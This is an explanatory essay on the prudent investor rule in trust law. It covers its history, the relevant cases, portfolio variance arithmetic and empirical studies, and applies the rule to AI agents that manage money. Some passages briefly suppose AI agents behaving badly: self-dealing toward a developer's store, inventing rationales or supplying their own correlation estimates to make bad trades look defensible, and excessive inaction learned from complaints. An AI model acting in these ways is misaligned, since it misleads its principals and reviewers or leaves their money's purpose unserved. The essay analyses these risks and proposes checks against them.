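# The prudent investor rule as a standard for risk-taking by AI agents

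## From lists of safe investments to the prudent investor rule

The prudent investor rule is the American legal standard for how trustees invest. A trustee is a person or firm that holds and manages property for the benefit of others. Under the rule, a court reviewing a trustee's work considers whether the risk of the whole portfolio suits the purpose of the money. Courts applying the older prudent man rule came to judge each investment on its own.

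An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as trades or purchases, without anyone approving each one. Its principal is the person or body it acts for. Suppose a principal gives an agent $100,000 to invest. Over a year the agent makes forty investments and loses money on fifteen of them, while the account as a whole grows by 6%. The principal could judge each investment separately or judge them all as a whole. Anyone who puts an agent in charge of resources faces this choice, and people have begun to give agents real money. Trustees have posed nearly the same problem for about three centuries, and judges and legislators long evaluated trustees decision by decision before they gave up that approach.

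### What a trustee owes

In a trust, a person called the settlor transfers property to a trustee, who manages it for one or more beneficiaries. John McLean, a Boston merchant, set up the most famous American example in his will, which left $50,000 to Jonathan and Francis Amory as trustees. His widow would receive the income from the money for life. After her death, the money itself, called the capital, would be split equally between Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital. All three were beneficiaries, but their interests conflicted, because high dividends suited the widow while the college and the hospital cared about how much capital would be left.

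A trust lets the settlor leave decisions to a trustee who can respond to changing markets and family circumstances. It also leaves the beneficiaries exposed, because the trustee controls money that is in substance theirs. American law therefore makes the trustee a fiduciary, someone legally required to act loyally and carefully for another. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2017) explain in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* that the two primary duties are loyalty and prudence, and that smaller duties, such as keeping records and keeping the beneficiaries informed, spell out what those two require in particular circumstances.

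A trustee owes beneficiaries both loyalty, which means acting solely in their interest, and prudence, which means using reasonable care, skill and caution. The prudent investor rule is mostly about prudence, and a trustee can breach one duty without breaching the other. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reprints the official comments to the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 (UPIA), the model statute that states the modern rule. One comment describes a trustee who invests trust money in a second mortgage on land that the trustee owns. Second mortgages are no longer off limits as such, but this investment is wrongful because of the self-dealing. An AI shopping agent that steered purchases toward its developer's own store would have the same kind of fault, however sensibly it took risks.

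Beneficiaries enforce both duties by suing. Trust law makes it hard for them to remove a trustee, and they usually cannot sell their interest, so it is mainly the threat of a lawsuit that keeps trustees in line, according to *The Prudent Investor Rule and Trust Asset Allocation* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2010). This does not fully carry over to an AI agent, which has no money of its own to lose, so a lawsuit would have to reach the person or company behind it.

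### The legal lists and Harvard College v. Amory

Shares in the South Sea Company, a British trading company, soared and then collapsed in 1720. Afterwards the English Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts, settled on a list of investments it would presume proper for trustees. Legislatures in England and across the United States later wrote such "legal lists" into statutes. The lists tended to include government bonds and first mortgages and leave out company shares, because the fear at the time was that borrowers would default.

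A list controls an agent by limiting what the agent can do. Anyone can check within minutes whether the agent kept to it. But as Schanzenbach and Sitkoff point out, an agent without the power to do harm often lacks the power to do what the principal wanted done. A company that gives an AI agent a fixed list of permitted purchases makes the same trade-off.

Massachusetts rejected the list in the dispute over McLean's will. The Amorys had invested the fund in shares of manufacturing and insurance companies, and the shares had fallen. Jonathan died, and when Francis tried to resign in 1828, the college and the hospital sued to make him cover the loss. Their lawyers relied on an English decision that securities were proper only if the government promised to repay the capital.

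In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory* (1830), Justice Samuel Putnam of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found risk in each of the supposedly safe investments. "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard," he wrote. Government securities had fluctuated as much as bank stock, and the government's credit had sunk badly at the close of the War of 1812. There were also too few of these securities to absorb all the trust money in the state. A shareholder could take a private company to court, whereas "the government can only be supplicated". Land also rose and fell in value, and the owner's title to it might turn out to be bad.

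If no investment is safe, a trustee's duty cannot be to find a safe one, so Putnam set a standard of conduct instead. A trustee must act faithfully, use sound discretion, and observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs" when they invest for the long term rather than speculate, considering both the likely income and the likely safety of the capital. Under this standard, Francis Amory owed nothing. McLean had moved nearly half his property into manufacturing stock in his last few years. The shares were worth the full $50,000 when the trustees chose them in February 1824, and the stock of one of the companies had risen 20% by the end of the following year.

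Putnam also relied on a second ground, that a probate court had already approved the choice of shares and nobody had appealed. *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (Begleiter, 1999) therefore classes Putnam's formula as dicta, meaning remarks that a court did not strictly need in order to decide the case. The formula still became the foundation of American trust investment law.

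### How a flexible standard hardened

Other states were slow to follow Massachusetts. In 1869 New York's highest court held in *King v. Talbot* that prudence excluded "all investments for an uncertain and doubtful rise in the market". It also ruled out common stock, reasoning that a trustee who buys shares hands the trustee's job to the company's directors. Begleiter reports that most states adopted legal lists between 1850 and the early 1900s. Opinion turned only in the late 1930s, when studies showed that trusts in the prudent man states had earned almost double the returns of trusts in the list states. In 1942 the American Bankers Association sponsored a model statute codifying Putnam's formula, and over the next decades many states replaced their lists with it.

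Trustees got less flexibility than the wording of the prudent man rule implied, because judges treated each decision as a precedent. Once a court had found a trustee imprudent for buying a second mortgage, later courts treated second mortgages as imprudent, whatever the trust or the price. These decisions added up to a new list, this time of forbidden investments, which included venture capital and real estate bought for resale. Most courts also counted precious metals, options, futures and even currency hedging (a way of reducing a risk) as speculative.

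The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, a 1959 summary of the law that judges consulted heavily, gave these bans an official form. As Schanzenbach and Sitkoff recount, it treated three kinds of purchase as presumptively improper: securities bought on margin (with borrowed money), discounted bonds, and "speculative" stock, which meant shares in any company without regular earnings and regular dividends that could reasonably be expected to continue. Federal, state and city bonds, corporate bonds, and first mortgages on land were ordinarily proper, so a cautious trustee in 1960 would have bought much the same investments as one in 1760.

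A small change of wording may be partly to blame. Putnam had written of prudent people managing their own affairs. Austin Fleming, a Chicago bank lawyer who criticised the rule in the 1970s, argued that the 1959 Restatement and the leading treatise on trusts had changed this to a prudent person managing somebody else's property, and that courts took the new version as a reason to put preserving capital above everything else.

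### Why judging each investment alone backfired

Financial economists had meanwhile developed a way to describe risk, and three of their terms are needed to explain what was wrong. The expected return of an investment is the average of its possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. If a share has an even chance of gaining 20% or losing 10% over a year, its expected return is 5%. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how widely they spread around that average. Both outcomes here are 15 percentage points from the average, so the volatility is 15%. A savings account that pays a guaranteed 5% has the same expected return and no volatility.

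Correlation measures how closely two returns move together, on a scale from -1, where they always move in opposite directions, to 1, where they always move in step. Begleiter gives the example of a strike at General Motors, which would probably push down its shares and might well lift those of Ford and Chrysler. The strike affects an investor who holds all three less than one who holds only General Motors. Because few pairs of investments have a correlation of exactly 1, spreading money among investments reduces the volatility of the total.

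When courts judged each investment separately, trustees got no credit for diversifying. Suppose one trust holds a single stock with a one-in-ten chance of collapsing, and another divides the same sum equally among twenty such stocks whose fortunes are independent. The second trust is far safer for its beneficiaries, because one collapse loses a twentieth of the capital instead of all of it. But there is about an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty stocks collapses, so the second trustee is much more likely to have a failed investment to explain in court, even if the other nineteen stocks have more than made up for the loss. The claim would be smaller, so this trustee would not necessarily pay more on average, but there would be more occasions to be sued. Judges could also look back at any single failure and persuade themselves that the danger had been obvious.

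Trustees therefore bought investments that seldom fail individually, above all government bonds. Fleming noticed that they also kept fallen shares long after an ordinary investor would have sold them, because a sale fixed the loss and the trustee could be liable for it however well the other investments had done. A principal who penalized an AI agent for each losing trade would give it a similar reason to keep losing investments, assuming the agent responds to such penalties.

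The bonds were not safe either, because they protected a trust against default but not against inflation. After fourteen years of 5% inflation, a fixed payment of $1,000 a year buys only about half as much, so a widow who lives on the payments becomes poorer even if no borrower defaults. The UPIA's comments, which the Maine Legislature reprinted, describe the long-term bond as an investment that once seemed ideal for trusts but turned out to carry a risk nobody had anticipated. This seems to me a familiar weakness of any fixed list, because people write such lists to guard against the last disaster.

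### The reform

In the early 1950s, Harry Markowitz formalised the idea of choosing a whole portfolio by its risk and return. Lawyers took about a quarter of a century to make use of it. John Langbein and Richard Posner, then law professors at the University of Chicago, began the campaign to apply it to trusts in 1976 with *The Revolution in Trust Investment Law*, a short article for practising lawyers. The article cited growing evidence that professional stock picking did not beat the market and might do worse. It recommended the "market fund", now called an index fund, which holds a broad slice of the market. It also warned that courts might one day hold trustees liable for sticking to the old methods.

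Bevis Longstreth, a New York lawyer, surveyed 200 fiduciaries for a 1986 book, including the country's fifty largest bank trust departments. A significant number believed that the prudent man rule prohibited certain investment techniques or made them questionable, and the bank trust departments felt the most constrained. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor, argued in 1987 that courts did not need to overrule the old cases because they could reinterpret them in light of what economists had since learned. According to Gordon, Austin Scott, who wrote the leading treatise, had accepted that trustees must take some risk but had no theory for judging how much was too much. Gordon wanted courts to let gains on some holdings offset losses on others, and he wanted diversification to be a general duty.

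The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that produces the Restatements, adopted the new rule in 1990 and published it in 1992 as part of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts. In 1994 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states to enact, issued the UPIA, with Langbein as its principal drafter.

Under the UPIA a trustee must follow an overall strategy whose risk and return suit the trust, and a court must judge each investment by its place in that strategy. The trustee must diversify unless special circumstances make it better not to, must keep costs reasonable, and must act only for the beneficiaries and impartially among them. No type of investment is forbidden in itself. The trustee may delegate investment decisions but must choose and monitor the delegate with care. A court judges the trustee's decisions by what the trustee could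 have known at the time, and compares the trustee with a prudent trustee of the same kind, professional or amateur. The settlor may change the standard in the terms of the trust.

State legislatures adopted the rule quickly by the standards of trust law. In the enactment dates that Schanzenbach and Sitkoff collected, Washington was first, in January 1985, ahead of the Restatement, and Mississippi was last, in July 2006. By then every state had the UPIA or a statute to similar effect. A 1974 federal statute applies a version of the rule to most private pension funds, and nearly every state applies it to charitable endowments through a separate uniform act of 2006. England, where the lists began, also abandoned them. Its Trustee Act 2000 allows a trustee to make any investment that an outright owner could make, provided that the trustee considers whether the investment suits the trust and whether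 the trust needs to diversify.

After the crash of 2008, some scholars argued that the new rule had encouraged trustees to invest heavily in shares. They called for a return to lists of approved investments, or for safe harbours, categories of investment that a trustee could choose without fear of liability. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff replied with data showing that the increase in shareholdings had not come from the banks with the smallest trusts, whose beneficiaries could least afford a loss.

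## Judging an investment by its effect on the whole portfolio

The reformers' main change is in section 2(b) of the UPIA, which requires courts to evaluate a trustee's decisions about individual assets by their place in the whole portfolio and in an "overall investment strategy" whose aims for risk and return suit the trust. Section 90(a) of the Restatement (Third) sets nearly the same test. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff note that it replaced the original section 227 in 2007 without material changes. Legislatures are still enacting the UPIA's test. The Utah Code's *Standard of care* (2025), in force since May 2025, repeats section 2(b) word for word.

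Under section 2(b), a court judges an investment "not in isolation" but by starting from the part it plays in the whole portfolio. Older courts started by asking whether the particular bond or share was safe enough for a trust. In *In re the Accounting of the Bank of New York* (1974), the New York Court of Appeals reviewed a fund that had grown substantially over four years. A guardian appointed to protect the beneficiaries objected to four of its shareholdings, including Boeing. The judges agreed that no investment sits in a "water-tight compartment" and that a trustee could point to diversification. But they kept their focus "on the individual security as such" and treated the rest of the portfolio as one factor among several. The bank won on all four holdings.

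The New York judges were cautious for a reason. If growth in the total excused every bad purchase, they wrote, trustees would be immune from liability whenever the market rose. Portfolio-level evaluation does not create this immunity, because the court asks how the trustee could have expected each investment to affect the risk and return of the whole portfolio. A decision can fail this test even if the portfolio made money.

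The "overall investment strategy" is a plan that sets out what the money is for, how much risk that purpose allows, and what mix of assets would match that level of risk. Without such a plan, a trustee could easily pick twenty sensible investments that all fall together. The test also covers "management" decisions, including decisions to keep an asset. A holding that suited the trust when the trustee bought it can stop suiting it because something else in the portfolio has changed.

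### What counts as the portfolio

The UPIA's official comment, which the Maine Legislature reprinted, defines the portfolio as the entire trust estate. This includes land, family businesses and personal property as well as shares and bonds, so a trustee who holds a farm and some bonds should consider them together.

Under the comment, an investment that would be imprudent alone can also become prudent if it is sensibly related to "other nontrust assets", and the act directs trustees to consider the beneficiaries' other resources. *Financial Advisers Can't Overlook the Prudent Investor Rule* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2016) gives the example of a mutual fund that holds foreign shares. The fund could improve the portfolio of someone who owns only American shares but worsen that of someone whose other accounts are already heavily invested in foreign ones.

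Courts do not always consider a beneficiary's other assets. John D. Rockefeller Jr. set up a trust in 1943 for his granddaughter, Lucy Waletzky, and by 1962 about 95% of it was in two oil stocks. The trustee bank sold most of them in 1967 and 1968. Waletzky later argued that keeping them would have earned her another $58 million. She also argued that the bank did not need to diversify this trust because she had other trusts and a personal fortune. In *Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.* (2025), the Surrogate's Court for New York County rejected the second argument because she had cited no authority for it and the trust's terms did not support it. The older standards governed those sales, so the ruling does not settle how a court would read the UPIA's comment.

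An AI agent that manages $100,000 for a principal worth $1 million may see only a tenth of the principal's portfolio. It could diversify the account it manages while buying more of what the principal already owns elsewhere, and it would not know unless someone told it about those other holdings.

### How a volatile asset can make a portfolio steadier

An investment's effect on a portfolio's risk can be quite different from its risk on its own. Gordon (1987), in *The Puzzling Persistence of the Constrained Prudent Man Rule*, uses the textbook case of an umbrella maker and a suntan lotion maker. Their profits move in opposite directions with the weather, so an investor who holds both gets steadier returns than one who holds either alone.

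The size of the effect follows from a formula. Suppose a portfolio has an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 18%. The trustee moves a tenth of it into a new asset that also has an expected return of 7%, but a volatility of 40%. The expected return of the mixture is a weighted average, so it stays at 7%. Volatility does not average in this way. The square of the mixture's volatility, called the variance, is

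σ² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the money in the old portfolio and the new asset (0.9 and 0.1), σ₁ and σ₂ are their volatilities (18 and 40, in percentage points), and ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation is -0.2, the three terms are:

- 0.9² × 18² = 262.4
- 0.1² × 40² = 16.0
- 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (-0.2) × 18 × 40 = -25.9

The terms add up to 252.5, and taking the square root gives a portfolio volatility of about 15.9%. That is down from 18%, although the new asset is more than twice as volatile as the old portfolio. The asset's own variance adds little because the formula multiplies it by 0.1², or one hundredth. The third term more than cancels that addition because the new asset tends to rise when the rest of the portfolio falls. Moving the same tenth into a bank deposit with no volatility would have left portfolio volatility at 16.2%, so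 here the volatile asset reduces it slightly more than cash does.

If the correlation is 0.8 instead, the third term becomes +103.7, the total is 382.1, and portfolio volatility rises to about 19.5%. The beneficiaries bear more risk with no increase in expected return.

| Correlation with the existing portfolio | Portfolio volatility after the move |
|---|---|
| -0.2 | 15.9% |
| 0 | 16.7% |
| 0.35 | 18.0% |
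| 0.8 | 19.5% |

The break-even correlation is about 0.35, so this asset would reduce the portfolio's risk even if it tended to move somewhat with the other holdings.

The size of the investment matters too. With a correlation of -0.2, portfolio volatility falls to a minimum of 15.0% when the new asset makes up about 21% of the total, then rises. Beyond about 42%, the portfolio is riskier than it was without the asset. A Massachusetts court came close to this idea in 1890. In *Appeal of Dickinson*, a trustee with a $16,000 fund had put about 20% of it into Union Pacific Railroad stock and later added another 15%. The court made him pay only for the loss on the later purchase, because the holding had become too large a part of the fund.

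Gordon found that nearly all the old decisions behind the ban on "speculative" investments involved trustees who had put too much of a fund into too few assets. One had put a third of a $3,000 fund into a new railroad, and another had put half of a $25,000 fund into obscure oil and car stocks. Both choices would be imprudent under portfolio theory. But later courts applied the ban even to small holdings in well-diversified funds.

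### Why no type of investment is imprudent in itself

A list of forbidden investments can only name assets, but the formula shows that an asset's effect on the portfolio also depends on how much of it the trustee buys, what else the trust holds and how the asset's returns move with those of the other holdings. The same asset can lower one trust's risk and raise another's, so no list can be right for both.

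Section 2(e) of the UPIA allows a trustee to invest in "any kind of property or type of investment" that is consistent with the act's other standards. The Restatement adds that "specific investments or techniques are not per se prudent or imprudent", so government bonds are no longer automatically approved and second mortgages are no longer automatically banned.

Options show how much harm the bans could do. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a set date, and it can easily expire worthless. Gordon describes a strategy that puts 90% of the money into Treasury bills (short-term loans to the American government) and 10% into options on shares. If every option expired worthless, the investor would lose at most about a tenth of the money, less the interest on the bills. If the market rose sharply, the options would pay well. The portfolio as a whole is fairly conservative,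 but a court that looked only at the options would conclude that the trustee was gambling.

Some courts judged each investment separately. In *First Alabama Bank v. Martin*, an Alabama case from the early 1980s, the court made a bank pay for losses on seventeen stocks and the bonds of six real estate investment trusts, although all of them were part of a well-diversified fund. The court checked each holding against fixed measures such as company size and credit rating. According to Gordon, these measures would exclude most publicly traded securities.

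Without the bans, a trustee can still make a bad purchase. A lottery ticket costs more than its expected winnings and offsets no other risk, so it is a poor investment for any trust. Trustees must also make a reasonable effort to check the facts. The UPIA's comment cites *Estate of Collins*, a 1977 California case in which trustees lent money on a second mortgage over undeveloped land without having it appraised, and accepted an unaudited financial statement. The court held them liable for the losses. Under the UPIA they could make such a loan, but they would still have to find out what the land was worth.

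### Telling a good trade from a bad one

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent's trades. Suppose an agent manages an account with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the stock market. Every month it spends $200 on put options, which pay out if the market falls sharply. In most months the market doesn't, and the $200 is lost. After a calm year the trade log shows twelve losses totaling $2,400. Gordon compares such hedges to insurance on the shares, with the cost of the hedge as the premium. If the price was fair and the principal needed the protection, the agent was right to buy the options, just as a homeowner is right to insure a house that does not burn down.

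Suppose another agent's account holds $20,000 in shares of one chipmaker, with a volatility of 40%, and $80,000 in bank deposits. The standard deviation of the account's value over a year is then $8,000. The agent moves $20,000 from the deposits into shares of a second chipmaker, which are equally volatile and have a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The trade earns 12%, or $2,400, but it also raises the standard deviation to about $15,600, almost as much as doubling the stake in the first chipmaker would have. With an uncorrelated company, the standard deviation would have been about $11,300.

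A reviewer who judged these agents by the profit on each trade would reward the one that nearly doubled its risk and penalize the one that had bought insurance. To judge them correctly, the reviewer needs to know the account's other holdings, since the same put options in an account with no shares would be a bet on a crash. The reviewer also needs to know the correlations, because otherwise the second chipmaker looks like diversification now that the account holds two companies instead of one. The reviewer needs to know the strategy too, since $15,600 is too much risk for some principals and what others asked for.

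Correlations are the hardest of these to obtain. People estimate them from past returns, and the estimates can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, a trustee who believed the correlation was -0.2 when it was 0.8 would have expected volatility of 15.9% and got 19.5%. An agent that supplies its own estimates can make almost any purchase look like a hedge, so I think the reviewer should get the estimates from another source.

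### Can any bad trade be defended as part of a strategy?

The drawback of the freedom in section 2(b) is that a trustee who has lost money on an investment can nearly always find another holding it might have offset and present the loss as part of a sensible plan. The old lists were crude, but they left no room for this defense. Sterk (2010), in *Rethinking Trust Law Reform*, would replace the open standard with safe harbors, partly to protect beneficiaries better against excessive market risk. The problem seems worse for AI agents, since a language model can write a plausible rationale for almost any trade in seconds.

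The usual reply is that the strategy must exist before the investment, because an investment cannot be part of a plan that does not yet exist. In *Matter of Estate of Cooper* (1996), the Court of Appeals of Washington applied this to a trustee whose results were good. Fermore Cooper managed a trust that paid him its income for life and would then pass to his late wife's children. He kept 87% of its marketable securities in bonds and similar assets, which suited him as the income beneficiary. Between 1978 and 1987 the marketable securities lost almost 4% of their purchasing power a year.

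The trust as a whole had nevertheless beaten the returns of a bank's trust department, largely because Cooper had sold shares in a small hotel company in 1983, after two rivals for control had bid up the price. He argued that the court should look only at the trust's total return. The judges replied that he had never weighed the bonds against the hotel shares, and that his strategy "could not have anticipated the gain". They upheld an award of $458,333 against him, before a credit for money he had overpaid into the trust. The Washington statute of the time was worded differently from the UPIA, but it also required trustees to consider each investment's role in the overall portfolio.

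Judges have disagreed about whether a trustee must weigh investments against each other beforehand. In *Baker Boyer National Bank v. Garver* (1986), a bank had put a trust's money mainly into bonds and other fixed-income securities, and argued that the trust's farmland balanced them. The bank lost because the evidence supported a finding that it had never weighed one against the other. A judge who disagreed with the result thought it "immaterial" whether the record showed conscious balancing, as long as the trust was in fact prudently diversified. This view has some merit, since what protects beneficiaries is the trust's holdings. But as Cooper's hotel shares show, a mixture that nobody planned may turn out well by luck, which does not make the trustee's next decision any better.

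Courts can also be lenient about what counts as proof of a plan. Waletzky complained that her grandfather's bank had no record of why it sold the oil stocks. A note from 1964 recorded a decision to take no action, and the notes mentioning diversification date from 1974 and 1978, years after the main sales. A law professor testified that the bank should have documented an investment plan before it sold. The Surrogate's Court preferred the evidence of two bank professionals, who said trust departments recorded transactions but not the reasons for them. It inferred a plan from the steady sales in small lots and the yearly reviews by a committee of senior staff.

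That may be fair to a bank that kept its files by hand in the 1960s, but it would be a poor standard for an AI agent, which can record its reasons before every trade with almost no effort. The record also has to be specific enough to rule out some trades, because almost any purchase fits a strategy of "seeking growth while managing risk". For the put options, the agent could write down in advance which holding they protect, how large a fall they cover, and how much it will spend on them in a year. A reviewer could then compare the trade with the plan whether or not the market fell.

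## Matching the level of risk to the purpose of the money

A trustee can plan a portfolio carefully, write down every reason and still take the wrong amount of risk. The second half of the UPIA's portfolio test addresses this by requiring "risk and return objectives reasonably suited to the trust", but it gives no figure. As Schanzenbach and Sitkoff note, the Restatement (Third) sets no general line between prudent and imprudent amounts of risk either, so the trustee has to work out the right amount for each trust.

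The official comment that the Maine Legislature reprinted compares a trust that supports "an elderly widow of modest means" with one that builds up money for "a young scion of great wealth", the heir of a rich family. The widow's trust has the lower risk tolerance, meaning that it can bear less loss or fluctuation, given its purpose and her dependence on it.

Much of the difference comes from the payments. Suppose each trust has $500,000 in shares, and the market falls by 40%, stays down for three years and then returns to where it began. The heir's trust pays nothing out, so it drops to $300,000 and recovers to $500,000. The widow's trust pays her $30,000 a year, and the trustee has to sell shares to make three payments while prices are low. Those shares would have been worth $150,000 after the recovery, so her trust ends with $350,000. It would have ended with $410,000 in a flat market,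 so the fall cost it $60,000, or two years of her income. The Restatement warns trustees in particular about "having to raise significant amounts of cash for distribution in a down market".

Section 2(c) of the act tells trustees what to look at. They must consider whichever of these circumstances are relevant:

- general economic conditions
- the possible effect of inflation or deflation
- the expected tax consequences of investment decisions
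- the part each investment plays in the whole portfolio
- the expected total return, counting both income and growth in value
- the beneficiaries' other resources
- the need for liquidity (ready cash), for regular income, and for preserving or increasing the capital
- any special value an asset has for the trust's purposes or for a beneficiary

The list is not exhaustive. The beneficiaries' other resources and their need for cash and income have the most effect on the level of risk, since a widow with a good pension can get through a bad year for the trust more easily than a widow without one. Other items mostly affect which assets the trustee should choose. Tax-exempt bonds pay less interest, so they may suit a trust whose beneficiary pays a high rate of tax, but according to the comment they would ordinarily be imprudent for a charity, which pays no tax.

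The drafters declined a suggestion to exempt small trusts from the rule, because they thought a trustee who considered these circumstances would already treat a small trust differently.

Many trusts have to serve a widow and an heir at once, as John McLean's did. Under the old accounting rules, interest and dividends went to the income beneficiary and any growth in value stayed in the capital. If the widow needed more income, the trustee might have to buy bonds even if more shares would have suited the trust as a whole. By 2017 every state but one had adopted at least one of two remedies. One lets the trustee reclassify growth as income. The other is a "unitrust", which pays the income beneficiary a fixed percentage of the trust's total value. A 4% unitrust worth $1 million pays $40,000 whether the year's return came from dividends or from rising prices, so the trustee can choose one level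 of risk for everyone.

### Willingness and capacity

"Risk tolerance" can mean either willingness, which is how someone feels about losing money, or capacity, which is how much they can lose before the money no longer serves its purpose. Either can exceed the other. A retired gambler, for example, may be very willing to risk money but have little capacity to lose it.

The prudent investor rule is mainly about the trust's capacity to bear risk. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff point out that the act refers to objectives suited "to the trust", so the trustee must rely on objective facts about the trust. The settlor fixes the trust's purposes at the start, and the beneficiaries' later preferences do not change them. The beneficiaries' willingness to take risk can still matter through consent, because traditional trust law lets them excuse a trustee from the usual standard if all of them are legally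 capable and none is misinformed.

An AI agent that asks its principal "How do you feel about risk?" learns how willing the principal is to take risk, but not how much the principal can afford to lose. Suppose the agent holds $100,000, and the principal needs $80,000 of it for a house next summer. The account can lose $20,000. A 20% fall in shares would cause that loss if all the money were in shares, and a 40% fall would if half were. To work this out, the agent needs to know the price of the house and when the principal plans to buy it.

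Unlike most trustees, the agent may be acting for the person who owns the money, and an adult is entitled to gamble with their own house deposit. It seems reasonable for the agent to stay within the principal's willingness or capacity to take risk, whichever is lower, unless the principal has seen the figures and chosen otherwise. If the principal is a pension fund or a charity, a loss would hurt people other than those giving the instructions, so the case for staying within capacity is much stronger.

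### Why too little risk can also be a breach

Under the Restatement, a trustee in doubt should not simply take less risk, because beneficiaries "can be disserved by undue conservatism as well as by excessive risk-taking". If the heir's trust keeps $100,000 in a deposit paying 2% while prices rise by 3% a year, after thirty years the balance will buy only what about $75,000 buys today. Fermore Cooper, the Washington trustee who kept most of a trust's securities in bonds, had to pay for a loss of this kind.

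Trustees have a personal financial reason to be too cautious. Professional trustees usually charge less than 1% of a trust's assets a year. On a trust of $1 million with a fee of 0.8%, a better mix of investments that earned an extra 2% would add $20,000 to the trust and $160 to the trustee's fee. A lawsuit over a loss would cost the trustee far more. The threat of a lawsuit pushed trustees only towards caution under the prudent man rule, but the prudent investor rule adds some threat of being sued for too much caution.

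The same imbalance could easily arise with AI agents. Customers will probably complain if an agent loses their savings, but few will notice if it leaves their retirement money in cash for ten years. An agent trained mostly on complaints would learn to do nothing. Under the prudent investor rule, that agent isn't safe, because doing nothing also puts the purpose of the customer's money at risk, though the harm takes longer to show.

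### Writing the level down and keeping to it

The "reasonably suited" standard is hard to check on its own. Professional trustees make this easier with an investment policy statement, a written document that fixes a portfolio's purpose, risk tolerance and target mix of assets. The UPIA does not mention these statements, but the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, expects them. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff report that, under the Comptroller's 2001 handbook, a statement should cover the account's risk tolerance, goals and required return, guidelines for dividing the money among types of asset, and a benchmark for judging performance. According to the handbook, not having a statement "invites a presumption of imprudent conduct". A separate federal regulation requires a national bank with discretion over an account's investments to review all the account's assets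 promptly after accepting it.

*Estate of Janes*, a New York case that Begleiter describes, involved an executor that had no investment plan. In 1973 a bank became executor of Rodney Janes's estate, which had about 71% of its securities in Eastman Kodak shares. The bank kept the shares as they fell from around $115 to around $60 in about a year. The bank said that it had reviewed and monitored the holding throughout. In 1997 the New York Court of Appeals upheld a judgment against the bank, noting that the bank had never formally analyzed the estate or set up an investment plan, and that for seven years it had carried out only routine reviews without considering alternatives. The court applied the older prudent man statute, so the expectation of a plan did not come from the UPIA.

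An account drifts from its target mix as prices change. Suppose a $100,000 account starts at the statement's target of 60% shares and 40% bonds. If the shares double and the bonds stay flat, the account is worth $160,000 and 75% of it is in shares. A 40% fall in shares would now reduce the account by 30% instead of 24%, even though nobody decided to take more risk. Rebalancing means buying and selling to get back to the target, which here means moving $24,000 from shares to bonds. The handbook recommends written guidelines on when to rebalance, usually a permitted range for each type of asset.

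In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), a dispute over a company pension plan, the Supreme Court held that a trustee must keep monitoring investments and remove imprudent ones, and that this duty is separate from the duty to choose well at the start. A new trustee gets a "reasonable time" to bring an existing portfolio into compliance. How long that is depends on taxes, trading costs and how easily the assets will sell.

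These documents would suit an AI agent well. Software can compare an account with a permitted range every minute without relying on the agent's explanation of its reasons. The software can't determine whether 60% was the right target, so a person still has to check the statement against the purpose of the money, looking at the house, the date and the price before looking at any trade.

### What trustees did after the reform

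In the late 1990s, Begleiter mailed a survey to 239 trust departments in Iowa to find out whether trustees were choosing investments this way. A statute similar to the UPIA but less explicit had been in force there for seven years. Twelve departments dropped out and 61 of the rest replied. Of those, 85% said they weighed risk against return when they built a portfolio. When asked what else they considered, 23% mentioned risk tolerance and 26% mentioned the length of the trust. Some of the others said they "use a conservative style of investment" or keep whatever the settlor had put into the trust. A quarter of respondents still thought the law prevented them from making investments they would otherwise choose, most often shares in small companies.

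The survey shows what Iowa trust officers said about their methods, and those most comfortable with the new approach may have been the most likely to reply. Begleiter also counted two combined replies as ten banks, and he advises caution because the numbers are small.

Trust holdings are better evidence. In an earlier study (2007), Schanzenbach and Sitkoff compared trusts before and after each state adopted the rule, using data from 1986 to 1997. Institutional trustees held 2 to 4 percentage points more stock afterwards, mostly in place of government bonds, and the effect grew over time.

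This showed that trustees had taken more risk, but not whether the extra risk had gone to trusts that could bear it, which was the question of their 2017 study. Banks report their trust holdings each year to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The reports do not describe individual trusts, but they give the number of accounts, so the study could calculate each bank's average account size. It used this as a proxy for risk tolerance, on the reasoning that a larger trust can keep up its payments through a bad market and that its beneficiaries probably have other money. States adopted the rule in different years, so the study could separate the law's effect from the general trend. The main analysis covered about 52,000 annual reports from 1986 to 2008.

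Stock rose by 3.3 percentage points overall after adoption. The table shows how the change varied with a bank's average account size, without and with adjustment for differences between the banks' parent companies. Dollar amounts are in 2010 prices.

| Bank's average trust account | Change in stock, unadjusted | Change in stock, adjusted for parent company |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter (below about $164,000) | -2.2 points, not significant | +4.9 points, not significant |
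| 25th to 90th percentile | +3.7 points, significant | +4.2 points, significant |
| Top tenth (above about $945,000) | +3.1 points, significant | +0.8 points, not significant |

The middle group's increase is the best-supported result. It grew from about 2 points in the first two years to about 6 points after five, as one would expect if trustees moved slowly to limit taxes and trading costs. There was no sign of it before adoption. Cutting the data off at 1997, before a wave of bank mergers, reduced the increase to 2.4 points.

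Schanzenbach and Sitkoff conclude that the rule did not affect the smallest trusts, but the table supports this less firmly than it supports the increase in the middle group. The adjusted estimate for the smallest accounts was as large as the one for the middle group, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 14. A simpler comparison of banks under the old and new law gives better support, because banks with small accounts held almost the same share of assets in stocks under both. Stocks were only 10 to 20% of assets in the quarter of banks with the smallest accounts for most of the period, so there is little sign that banks were investing the smallest trusts heavily in stocks.

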